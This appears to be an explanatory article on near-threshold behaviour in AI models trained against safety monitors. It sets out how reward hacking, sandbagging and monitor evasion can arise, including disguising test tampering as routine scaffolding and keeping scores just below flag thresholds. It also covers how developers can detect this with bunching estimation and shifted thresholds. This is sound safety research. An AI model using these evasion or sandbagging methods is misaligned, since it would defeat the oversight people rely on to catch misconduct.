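# Near-threshold behaviour in AI models trained against safety monitors

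## What would it mean for a model to stay just below a threshold?

A model shows near-threshold behaviour when its outputs score slightly below the level at which a safety system would act, but it still does some or all of what the system is meant to catch. Developers run monitors over what a language model writes or does, and they penalise or block whatever scores too high. They also test whole models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, and attach consequences to a high result. In both cases, a low score is good news only if it reflects the model's real conduct or ability, and a model can score low for other reasons.

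### How reinforcement learning changes a model

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, which runs in a loop. The model receives a prompt, such as a programming problem, and samples an answer by drawing each next piece of text at random according to its own probabilities, so one prompt can yield many different answers. A program or another model gives the answer a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less so. After some hundreds of rounds, the model's behaviour has shifted towards whatever earned high rewards, which may or may not be what the developers intended.

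Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a version of this loop that Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to do mathematics. GRPO samples a whole group of answers to the same prompt and compares them only with one another. Each answer receives an "advantage":

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

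Suppose four answers to a prompt earn rewards of 3.5, 0.5, 3.5 and 0.5. The average is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. Training makes the first and third answers more probable and the other two less probable. If all four had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that prompt, a weakness that *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) also points out. The model therefore learns from a monitor's penalties only when they differ between answers in the same group.

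GRPO also includes a KL penalty, which limits how far training moves the model from a reference model, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have drifted from the reference model's, and the algorithm subtracts a multiple of it, β, from the quantity it maximises. The penalty is there because optimising too hard for a reward tends to exploit the reward's errors. A large β heavily penalises elaborate new habits. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04; Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used 0.001.

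Reward hacking means earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. Wong and colleagues built a clear example. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on programming problems whose prompts mention that a function named run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model's answer contains its own function of that name, that function replaces the real one. A wrong solution can then earn the same 3.0 points as a correct one, plus the 0.5 points that any program earns for compiling.

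### From a score to a flag

One remedy is to add a monitor to the training loop. The monitor is a classifier, probe or judge model that scores each output for suspected misbehaviour.

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that pass through its layers as it produces text. Researchers fit the probe on examples they have labelled as, for instance, honest or deceptive. The probe that Wong and colleagues used gives each response a score between 0 and 1. An LLM judge is a second language model instructed to rate the first model's output. In the same study, the judge was usually the much larger Qwen3 235B, which returned a whole number from 0 (a straightforward attempt at the task) to 10 (a response aimed entirely at manipulating the evaluation). A reasoning monitor resembles a judge but reads the chain of thought, the working that many models write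 out before they answer or act. A plan to cheat may be visible there even if the finished code looks ordinary.

Developers combine several kinds of monitor. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes activation classifiers that run on every token its stronger models sample during training and evaluations with tools. Suspicious activity goes to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

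A monitor needs a threshold, the score at or above which an output is flagged. During training, a flag may subtract reward or remove the answer from the batch, and in deployment it may halt a task. Setting the threshold is a compromise between missing bad outputs and flagging acceptable ones, as invented scores for five bad and five acceptable outputs show.

| Output | Score | In fact | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
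|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | bad | flag | flag | flag |
| B | 0.88 | bad | flag | flag | flag |
| C | 0.74 | acceptable | – | flag | flag |
| D | 0.66 | bad | – | flag | flag |
| E | 0.52 | bad | – | flag | flag |
| F | 0.45 | acceptable | – | – | flag |
| G | 0.31 | bad | – | – | flag |
| H | 0.22 | acceptable | – | – | – |
| I | 0.12 | acceptable | – | – | – |
| J | 0.05 | acceptable | – | – | – |
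| True positive rate | | | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| False positive rate | | | 0 of 5 (0%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The true positive rate is the share of bad outputs that the monitor flags at a given threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold generally raises both, though one may stay the same. At a threshold of 0.85, one of the coding probes in the study by Wong and colleagues caught 13% of reward hacks and wrongly flagged 0.8% of acceptable answers. At 0.48 the figures were 51% and 9.6%, and at 0.29 they were 88% and 39.7%. The researchers had chosen the 0.29 threshold to give a 10% false positive rate on a dataset about general deception, but that calibration did not carry over to code.

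Judges are also harder to calibrate, because their whole-number ratings leave few possible thresholds. DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the judges in the study, wrongly flagged 11% of acceptable coding answers even when only its top rating counted as a flag.

A high threshold gives a model a lot of room to misbehave without being flagged. At a threshold of 0.85, 87% of the hacks went unflagged before the model had any chance to adapt to the probe. Developers can't just lower the threshold until that room is gone, because they also need to limit false positives. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI warned users in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safety checks would sometimes stop legitimate work.

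### Capability thresholds

Capability thresholds apply to a whole model instead of a single output. Developers test the model for dangerous abilities, and a result above some level triggers safeguards or delays release. Anthropic published an early policy of this type in 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the principle as an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model exceeds a certain capability level, stricter protections follow. Since 2023, every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a framework that covers advanced cyber threats, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that such frameworks have also influenced laws, including California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

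Whether a model reaches a threshold can affect how it is developed and when it is released, as happened with OpenAI's Astra. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards in place during development. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule this out for Astra, and it paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet tighter security requirements. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold and had delayed parts of the model's development and release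 to strengthen its protections. If the evaluations had come out lower, much of that delay would presumably not have happened.

Official thresholds are seldom numbers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its thresholds in words, such as AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. The company acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed one. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses verbal definitions, called Critical Capability Levels, and places "alert thresholds" below them. These may draw on test results and expert judgement, and warn that a model could reach the critical level before its next full assessment. A model that "stays just below a capability threshold" would therefore usually be staying below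 a score on a particular test that contributes to a wider judgement.

Performing below one's ability on an evaluation is called sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that it could lead a developer to release a capable model with fewer safeguards than it needs. The usual precaution is elicitation, which is prompting or extra training meant to bring out the model's full performance.

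### Three ways for the flags to disappear

An invented example helps to distinguish the possible outcomes. A company trains a model to write short Python programs and rewards it when a test script passes. The model learns to replace the script with one that always reports success, and does so for 40 of every 100 programs. The company then adds a monitor that scores each program from 0 to 1 for signs of tampering, and penalizes the model for any score of 0.5 or above. At first the monitor flags 32 of the 40. After several hundred more rounds of training, it flags hardly any.

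The engineers also keep a copy of the tests on a separate machine, where the model's code cannot overwrite it. This is a behavioural check, a test of what the model did that makes no use of the monitor's score. Depending on what the model has learned, the engineers could find any of the following:

| | Tampering programs per 100 | Of these, flagged | Scores of the tampering programs |
|---|---|---|---|
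| Before training against the monitor | 40 | 32 | spread from 0.3 to 0.95 |
| Bunching below the threshold | 40 | 1 | mostly 0.40 to 0.49 |
| Floor scores, behaviour continues | 40 | 1 | mostly 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Real fall in the behaviour | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

In the bunching case, the model still swaps out the test script but leaves in two or three genuine checks, which lowers its score from 0.7 to 0.45. Bunching means that more scores lie just on the unflagged side of the threshold than would lie there without the threshold. The comparison matters because a judge that often answers "4" will produce many fours wherever the threshold is, and if the threshold happens to be 5, those fours will look like bunching. Bunching alone also doesn't show how much misconduct remains. If the model had cut its tampering to one test in ten, which would be a partial improvement for the company, its scores might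 cluster in the same place.

With floor scores, the model still replaces the whole script but adds a comment that presents the replacement as routine scaffolding. The monitor then rates these programs no higher than honest ones. No suspicious cluster of scores appears at 0.45, but the company is arguably worse off than under bunching, because lowering the threshold would no longer help. Bunching and floor scores both count as evasion, a learned change that lowers the monitor's score while the unwanted behaviour continues.

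A real fall in tampering produces almost the same monitor scores. The model writes honest programs, some of which fail, and they score low because they contain no tampering. The number of flagged tampering programs is the same in all three cases. A plot of the scores would show the bunching, but only the separate machine can distinguish floor scores from a real fall.

The same division applies to capability tests. If a score of 60 triggers safeguards, a model that could score 80 might score 57 or 5 instead, while another model might score low because it can't do the tasks. Evaluators would use elicitation, instead of a separate machine, to tell these cases apart.

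### Two routes to the same scores

The model in the example does not need to represent the threshold of 0.5 to stay below it. Suppose it samples four programs for one prompt, with the rewards that Wong and colleagues used and a penalty of 3.0 for a flag. An honest and correct program earns 3.5. A tampering program with a monitor score of 0.7 earns 3.5 and loses 3.0, which leaves 0.5. A tampering program with a score of 0.45 earns 3.5 and is not penalised. An honest program that fails the tests earns 0.5. These are the four rewards from the GRPO calculation above, so the advantages are again +1, −1, +1 and −1, and training reinforces the unflagged tampering program exactly as strongly as the honest and correct one. Over many rounds, training favours whatever kinds of tampering get low monitor scores. Wong and colleagues observed this kind of evasion in models whose only information about the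 monitor was the penalty.

A program with a score of 0.02 would also have kept its 3.5, so this reward is higher for scores below the line but doesn't increase as they fall further. Whether scores then settle near the line depends on what the model would lose by lowering them more.

A model could also stay below a threshold because it knows where the threshold is. If it reads in its prompt, or has read in its training data, that a score of 60 brings restrictions, it could aim for 57 on its first attempt, without any reward for doing so. It would need to recognise the test, have some reason to avoid the restrictions, and control its performance fairly precisely. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which models detected that they were being evaluated and imitated weaker systems. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra that the model could underperform undetected when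 testers pushed it to evade the monitors.

Selection by reward is only loosely tied to monitors, and deliberate aim is only loosely tied to capability tests. A model can deliberately aim below a monitor's threshold if a developer tells it where the threshold lies. A model can also underperform on a capability test without planning to, for instance, as Taylor and colleagues note, when a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge only hides it. Selection and deliberate aim should still leave different traces. A habit that grew out of selection fits the threshold used during training and may well persist after the developer switches the monitor off. A model that aims below a stated number should change its score when the number in the prompt changes.

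## When does staying just below a threshold pay best?

Staying just below a threshold earns the most reward when both crossing it and falling well short of it reduce an output's reward. Economists and computer scientists have studied this for decades in people who face tests, fines and audits, and their models predict that scores will cluster at the cutoff. A similar calculation for an AI model in training also predicts a cluster, but it has a different shape and depends on a few conditions that may not hold.

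### People who face a cutoff

Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose credit score reaches a cutoff, and applicants can raise their scores, at some cost, without becoming more likely to repay. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt and colleagues, 2015) treats such problems generally and gave the field its name. The decision-maker announces a rule, and people change their features if the benefit exceeds the cost, so the decision-maker must anticipate those changes when choosing the rule.

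Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, give the response to a simple threshold t. Acceptance is worth 1 to each person, and raising a score costs more the further it has to rise. Call C the distance at which the cost reaches 1. A person whose score is x then presents the score x′:

x′ = t, if x lies between t − C and t

x′ = x, otherwise

People already above the threshold t have no reason to move, and people more than C below it would lose more by moving than they would gain from acceptance. Everyone in between moves exactly to t, because they would lose more by going further and gain nothing extra.

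Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, use an example with scores from 1 to 100, where people are truly qualified from 50 upwards. Each extra point takes effort equal to a third of the value of acceptance, so nobody gains by climbing more than two points. If the decision-maker sets the cutoff at 52, people at 50 and 51 climb to it and people at 49 stay where they are. The rule then accepts exactly the qualified people, but those at 50 and 51 have to spend effort on looking more qualified. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, prove more generally that moving a linear classifier's threshold as far as people can profitably move cancels the effect of gaming. They also show that, when each feature takes a fixed amount of effort per unit to change, people change only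 the feature that raises their score with the least effort.

Suppose a monitor flags outputs that score 0.5 or higher, avoiding a flag is worth 2 points of reward, and lowering an output's score by 0.1 takes away 1 point. Outputs that would have scored between 0.5 and 0.7 move to just under 0.5, while an output at 0.9 keeps its score and is flagged, because moving it below 0.5 would lose more reward than it gains. A plot of the scores would show a spike just below 0.5 and an empty stretch from 0.5 to 0.7. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2024) uses the height of the spike in this model to estimate how far agents can move.

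Real data seldom show such a sharp spike at a threshold. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point to American credit scores from 2003, which show no visible jump at 620, a common cutoff for cheaper loans. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds them to the next half star, although restaurants can profit from fake reviews. In a field experiment in Kenya, people who knew the exact formula of a scoring app changed their behaviour in roughly the right direction, but with a lot of scatter. The exception is New York's high school exit exams, where scores did jump at the pass mark until a grading reform in 2012 because teachers had been marking papers up to just over the line. A sharp spike is plausible when, like these teachers, people know the cutoff and can set the score themselves.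 Jagadeesan and colleagues propose that most people instead respond to a slightly wrong idea of the threshold, which turns the spike into a smooth hump.

Tax audits give firms another reason to stop at the cutoff, one that doesn't depend on the cost of moving. In *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement* (2026), Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos build on a 1993 model by Sanchez and Sobel in which the authority audits only reports of profit below a cutoff. If the fine is twice the evaded tax, auditing half of those reports is enough to deter false ones, because the expected fine then equals the tax saved. With a cutoff of 60, a firm with a profit of 40 reports 40. Firms with profits of 70 and 500 both report 60, since a higher figure means more tax and a lower one risks an audit. Reports therefore bunch on the unaudited side of the cutoff, and they come from firms with any profit above it, because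 misreporting itself costs nothing.

The same paper also describes relabelling. If the authority sets a lower cutoff for some kinds of activity, such as research, and doesn't check the labels, firms both relabel their activity and report less profit. A monitor that is lenient towards anything presented as test scaffolding has a similar weakness.

### The policy that training aims for

A language model in training doesn't start with one output and pay to move it, because training shifts the probabilities of all its outputs at once. Write π₀(y) for the probability of output y before reinforcement learning, r(y) for its reward and β for the weight of the KL penalty. Training looks for the policy π that maximises average reward minus β times the divergence from π₀. The solution, which *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces through statistical physics and control theory,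 is:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula follows from rewriting the objective as β·log Z minus β times the divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*.

If one output earns Δ more reward than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other's by exp(Δ/β). Two outputs with equal rewards therefore keep their original relative probability. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives this property for whole classes of equally rewarded outputs.

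Now suppose the monitor's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 before training. Let the task reward equal the score, so outputs with more of the flagged property earn more reward, and let outputs scoring 0.5 or above lose 2 points. With β = 0.2, the formula gives the shares in the table. In the last column, the penalty still applies but the task reward is the same for every output.

| Monitor score | Before training | After training, no penalty | After training, with penalty | With penalty, equal task reward |
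|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 10% | 0.4% | 5.8% | 20% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 10% | 0.7% | 9.6% | 20% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 10% | 1.2% | 15.8% | 20% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 10% | 2.0% | 26.0% | 20% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 10% | 3.3% | 42.8% | 20% |
| 0.5 and above | 50% | 92.4% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Without a penalty, training pushes nearly all outputs above 0.5, leaving only about 3% between 0.4 and 0.5. With the penalty, that band holds about 43%. The penalty makes each output above the threshold about 22,000 times less likely relative to unflagged outputs. The freed probability goes to the unflagged outputs in proportion to their existing shares, so every band below 0.5 ends up with about 13 times its share in the no-penalty column. The predicted share of outputs therefore rises up to the threshold and then drops sharply, rather than forming the isolated spike of strategic classification.

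When all outputs receive the same task reward, the share just below the threshold rises only from 10% to 20%, and so does the share at the very bottom. This is truncation, in which the flagged outputs disappear and the others keep their relative proportions. Bunching therefore requires a reward that rises with the flagged property.

Whether average reward rises with the monitor's score depends on the task. In the coding experiments by Wong and colleagues, a program either passes the tests or fails, so two tampering programs that both pass earn the same reward. Average reward could still rise with the score if thorough tampering passes more reliably than less thorough tampering. If faking a single check works as well as faking all of them, average reward stays flat as the score rises, and the formula predicts at most truncation.

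The prediction also fails when tampering is easy to disguise. In the table, an output can earn more only by scoring higher, but the program with the reassuring comment tampered fully and still scored close to zero. With the numbers used here, it would earn a reward of 1, while an undisguised program just under the threshold earns 0.5. Training would therefore multiply the disguised program's probability relative to the undisguised one by exp(0.5/0.2), or about 12. Disguised programs could start out 12 times rarer than near-threshold ones and still be equally common at the end. Bunching just below the threshold is most likely when the monitor measures the rewarded property so directly that lowering the score means giving up some of the reward.

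A weaker KL penalty concentrates more outputs just below the threshold. With β = 1, about 20% of outputs score between 0.4 and 0.5, and 18% cross the threshold. With β = 0.04, about 92% score between 0.4 and 0.5. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so its β isn't directly comparable with the one in the formula, but a weaker KL penalty should still bring scores closer to the threshold.

### Noise moves the best score down

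So far the monitor has given each output an exact score. Suppose instead that it adds random error, normally distributed with standard deviation σ. An output with true score s then earns, on average:

s − 2 · Pr(s + noise ≥ 0.5)

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, analysed an expression of the same form. Their defendant gains from a risky activity and pays a fixed fine if a court finds that the activity exceeded a standard whose exact position nobody knew beforehand. The defendant does best to increase the activity until the next small gain equals the fine times the added chance of paying it. For the monitor, that rule gives these results:

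| σ | Best score | Chance of a flag at that score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 4.8% |

Noise in the monitor's scores widens the gap between the best score and the threshold, because an output needs a margin of safety. The noise matters more here than the size of the penalty. At σ = 0.05, doubling the penalty from 2 to 4 only lowers the best score from 0.38 to 0.37. When starting scores are evenly spread, the trained policy's most probable score is the one in the table, with other outputs spread around it. If the monitor is noisy, a search for bunching just under 0.5 could miss this peak entirely.

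Calfee and Craswell note that a court's errors in measuring conduct have the same marginal effect as uncertainty about the standard. By the same argument, a model that can't control its score precisely should leave a margin below the threshold even when the monitor is exact. A probe always gives the same activations the same score, so with probes most of the margin would have to come from the model's imprecision.

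This caution disappears once σ passes about 0.76, which is wide compared with a scale from 0 to 1, and the best score jumps to 1. The flag then depends so little on the score that lowering the score isn't worth the lost reward. *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) describes the same pattern in law, where some uncertainty makes people more careful than the standard requires, but a lot of it makes them less careful.

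They also explain why noise spreads out the cluster just below the threshold. When everyone knows the legal standard, people with very different costs of care all choose exactly the required level. When the standard is uncertain, those with higher costs choose less care. Training prompts differ in a similar way, since tampering earns more on some problems than on others. At σ = 0.2, the best score is 0.09 if a point of score earns half as much as before, and 0.27 if it earns twice as much. With an exact monitor, the best score would be just under 0.5 for all of these problems.

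### Small penalties and graded ones

A threshold holds outputs back only if the penalty for crossing it exceeds the extra reward. In the running example, an output just below 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5 and one at the top of the scale gets 1 minus the penalty, so crossing is the better choice whenever the penalty is under 0.5. The trained policy changes gradually around that point. With a penalty of 0.3, 73% of outputs end up above the threshold; with 0.5, exactly half do; and with 1, about 8% do.

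In the coding task, likewise, if the penalty for a flag were 1.0 point instead of 3.0, a flagged program that tampers would still score 2.5 points, compared with 0.5 for an honest program that fails. On problems too hard for the model to solve honestly, training would keep reinforcing tampering even if the monitor caught it every time.

A developer could also replace the threshold with a penalty proportional to the score. If the penalty is k times the score, the net reward is (1 − k)·s. This is a straight line, so the best score is at one end of the scale unless k = 1, when reward and penalty cancel and training changes nothing. With k = 2, about 40% of outputs land in the lowest tenth of the scale and only 5% between 0.4 and 0.5. With k = 0.5, scores drift towards the top. A linear penalty therefore gives the policy no incentive to aim for a particular middle score, though real training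 runs may not follow the straight line.

Other graded penalties can still make scores gather at one value. Suppose the penalty is zero up to a score of 0.5 and then rises by 3 per unit of score. Net reward rises up to 0.5 and falls after it, so scores gather there much as they did under the fixed penalty. The margin for noise is smaller, however. At σ = 0.05, the best score is 0.48 instead of 0.38, because a slight overshoot now incurs only a small penalty. Similarly, Calfee and Craswell found that the incentive to overcomply with the law comes from the lump sum due for a slight violation, and that it disappears if damages start from zero at the legal limit.

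### Random thresholds

Keeping a fixed threshold secret does little during training, because the penalties reveal where it is. Drawing a new threshold for each output changes where outputs bunch. Suppose the draw is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and a flag still carries a penalty of 2. Between those points, the expected penalty grows by 5 per unit of score, while the task reward grows by only 1. The best score is therefore 0.3, so outputs bunch at the bottom of the range.

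If the threshold is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the chance of a flag equals the score s, so a penalty of 2 per flag gives an expected penalty of 2s. This is the same as the linear penalty with k = 2, and it pushes scores towards the minimum. With a penalty of 1 per flag, the expected penalty cancels the task reward and the policy stays where it started.

For human applicants, Braverman and Garg regard that last result as a success, because they judge a rule by its accuracy minus the effort that qualified people waste on gaming it. Under fairly general assumptions about the effort needed to change features, the best random rule by this measure raises the chance of acceptance so slowly that nobody gains by changing theirs. A developer would value the result differently, because although the monitor's scores would keep their original meaning, the model would go on misbehaving as often as it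 did at the start.

Another weakness of random rules in Braverman and Garg's model is that the decision-maker has to be able to commit to them. Once people have stopped gaming, the decision-maker could classify them more accurately with a fixed cutoff, but if people expect that switch, they'll start gaming again. Committing is probably easier for a developer than for a university or a bank, since the random draw can be part of the training code.

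Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, study choosing a classifier at random for each case. The best random mixture is never worse than the best single classifier, since a mixture can put all its weight on one. They prove that it is strictly better if the best single classifier still makes errors and another, equally good one cannot be gamed in the same way. This is a reason to choose at random between different kinds of monitor, such as a probe and a judge, and not only between thresholds on one score. An output that scores below the lowest threshold passes whichever threshold is drawn, but a comment that misleads a judge may have no effect on a probe. However, the result applies to the best possible mixture, which a developer would still have to find.

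### What training may not reach

All the shares above describe the optimum, which a real training run may not reach. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, as only an approximate optimiser of this objective, with errors from sampling, the reward model and working out which parts of an answer earned the reward.

A training run might stall when little gain remains. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the standard result that a policy's shortfall from the optimum equals β times its divergence from the optimal policy. In the running example with a fixed penalty of 2, the untrained model has an objective value of −0.5. A policy that only drops the flagged outputs and keeps the rest in the same proportions reaches 0.11, and the optimum is 0.16. Dropping the flagged outputs therefore brings more than nine-tenths of the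 possible improvement, and a short run could end there with little bunching just below the threshold.

GRPO may work against this stall because it rescales rewards within each group. A group split evenly between rewards of 0.40 and 0.44 produces the same advantages as one split evenly between 0.5 and 3.5, so training keeps pushing towards the higher-scoring answers even after flags have become rare.

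The model must also produce near-threshold outputs before training can reinforce them. If only one answer in a million has the right kind of partial tampering, a run that samples 50,000 answers has a 95% chance of never producing one. With β = 0.2, such answers would stay rare even at the optimum, because training could make them at most about 12 times more likely relative to outputs that score zero. With β = 0.02, they should dominate under the formula, but a run that never samples them can't reinforce them directly. It would need intermediate outputs that each score slightly higher than the last, so that training could approach the threshold in steps.

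## How can one test whether scores pile up below a threshold?

A cluster of scores below a threshold is bunching only if fewer scores would be there without the threshold. A test therefore has to estimate how the scores would be distributed without it. Economists developed a method for this, called bunching estimation, to study people who report incomes right at the level where their tax rate changes. The same arithmetic works for any score and any threshold.

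### The estimator step by step

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, apply the method to public purchasing in Colombia. If the estimated value of a purchase is low enough, a public body can use a quick "small-purchase" procedure, with a five-day invitation and an award to the lowest bidder. Above the threshold the rules are stricter, so an official who wants to avoid them has a reason to write down a lower estimate. The calculation goes as follows:

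1. Divide each estimated value by the threshold that applied to that buyer in that year, so that the threshold is always at 1.
2. Count the purchases in narrow bins, here 1% of the threshold wide and running from 0.5 to 1.5.
3. Set aside the bins that the threshold may have distorted, here those from 0.95 to 1.04.
4. Fit a smooth curve (a polynomial) to the remaining bins and extend it across the gap. The curve predicts how many purchases the missing bins would hold if there were no threshold.
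5. Subtract the prediction from the actual count in the missing bins below the threshold. The difference is the excess mass.

The five bins below the small-purchase threshold held about 57,700 purchases, and the curve predicted about 8,100. The excess was 49,631. Economists usually divide the excess by the average predicted count per bin, which here gives a ratio of 30.8.

The researchers repeated the calculation with 80 combinations of curve and gap. The excess ranged from 42,447 to 58,917. The ratio varied proportionally more, from 14.4 to 54.3, because its denominator is a small predicted number that depends heavily on the curve.

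### Why a single distribution is not enough

The method assumes that the distribution would have been smooth without the threshold. Under that assumption, Goff's *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* accepts a spike as strong evidence that people respond to the threshold in some way. Estimating how far they moved requires stronger assumptions.

Suppose 300 extra taxpayers report incomes exactly at a threshold. If there would otherwise have been 100 taxpayers per $1,000 of income above it, the extra taxpayers came from up to $3,000 above the threshold, but if there would have been only 10, they came from up to $30,000 above. We can't tell from the data which is right, because these people no longer report their original incomes.

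*Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2022) proves that this problem has no general solution at a kink, a threshold where only the tax rate changes, because for any strength of response, some hidden distribution would produce exactly the incomes observed. A notch, a threshold that triggers a lump-sum charge, is easier to analyse because it leaves an empty stretch just above the threshold whose width shows how far people moved.

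A monitor with a fixed penalty creates a notch, but the shortcut probably won't work for a trained model. Under the formula for the optimal policy, a fixed penalty makes all outputs above the threshold rarer by the same factor, so the empty stretch runs to the top of the scale and has no upper edge to measure.

Fitting a curve also works badly here, because the economists' version assumes that the threshold affects only nearby scores, whereas training shifts the whole distribution. In the earlier example with a penalty of 2 and β = 0.2, each of the five bands below 0.5 holds about 1.65 times the share of the band below it. A smooth curve through the first four would predict the fifth almost exactly, so the estimator would find no excess, even though the penalty raises that band's share from 3.3% to 42.8%.

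Goff recommends checking the assumed curve against a reference distribution, such as incomes before a threshold existed or after it moved. Two thirds of the 27 published bunching papers he examined presented such a distribution.

### Moving the threshold

Colombian law groups public bodies into five bands by annual budget and defines each band's thresholds as multiples of the minimum wage. The wage changes every January, so the thresholds in pesos do too, by between 3.5% and 23% a year. In the lowest band, the small-purchase threshold was 36.4 million pesos in 2024 and 39.9 million in 2025. If officials were only choosing convenient round numbers, purchases would keep piling up at the same values after the threshold changed.

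The pile moved with the threshold. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño estimated bunching for each of the five bands at each of the five small-purchase thresholds. The bunching ratio averaged 32.4 at a body's own threshold and −0.9 at the other four. When they used the previous year's threshold, the ratio was −1.3. Slightly negative ratios are unsurprising, since a real pile elsewhere can pull the fitted curve upwards.

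Other comparisons gave similar results. For the two lowest bands, the researchers replaced the fitted curve with purchases by bodies in higher bands, at the same peso values and in the same year. The excess came to 41,165, compared with 34,223 from the curve. Consulting contracts, which follow the same procedure at any value, showed no bunching below the separate threshold for open tenders. In Chile, there was no pile below a threshold after the government abolished it in 2024.

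Some procedures without a value limit showed small excesses, with ratios of 0.4 to 1.2 in the main dataset. Most of these purchases were at exactly the threshold value, perhaps because officials find it a convenient budget figure. The researchers conclude that this habit accounts for at most about a tenth of the main result.

### A protocol for a trained model

To run the equivalent test on a language model, one trains the same starting model several times, changing only the threshold. In an additional run, the monitor scores outputs but applies no penalty, so it doesn't influence them. The starting model can't replace this run, because training on the task alone also shifts the scores.

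The formula shows what bunching would look like in such a test. The table uses the earlier example, in which outputs with higher monitor scores earn more task reward.

| Monitor score | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 50.6% | 15.8% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | under 0.1% | 42.8% | 14.9% | 3.3% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 40.6% | 8.8% |

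In each run with a penalty, the score band just below the threshold contains the most outputs. If all outputs earned the same task reward, the scores would still stop at the threshold, but outputs would not become more common towards it. Researchers therefore need to look for a peak that moves with the threshold, because a cutoff that moves with it shows only that training removed the flagged outputs.

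To see whether scores peak just below the threshold, researchers need the score of every output, including the flagged ones that training discards. An average or a flag rate won't show a peak. They also need to check the behaviour of the same outputs, for example with hidden tests, and plot misbehaving and acceptable outputs separately, because acceptable outputs can pile up too. If a monitor often flags honest code by mistake, training will reward honest code that scores slightly lower, and the resulting pile would contain no misconduct.

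The Colombian study includes something close to a behavioural check. Colombian law allows a public body to enlarge a contract by up to half after awarding it. Of the purchases that officials had shifted below the tender threshold, 46.2% eventually cost more than that threshold.

A threshold also has to separate answers to the same prompt, or the model learns nothing from it under GRPO. *The Halt Vector* (2026) reports this failure with limits on answer length. Across 3,000 maths problems with eight attempts at each, a single limit gave no usable signal on about 52%, because some problems needed 2,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and others 7,000. A separate limit for each problem, based on the lengths of its correct answers, reduced the share to about 1%. A monitor's threshold could fail in the same way if some prompts always produce high scores and others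 always produce low ones.

Each threshold needs several training runs with different random seeds, because the same chance events in training affect every output from a run. Ten thousand outputs from one run are therefore much weaker evidence than ten thousand independent observations. When Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño allowed for shocks common to a whole band in a given year, their standard errors became about five times larger.

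### What can imitate or hide a pile

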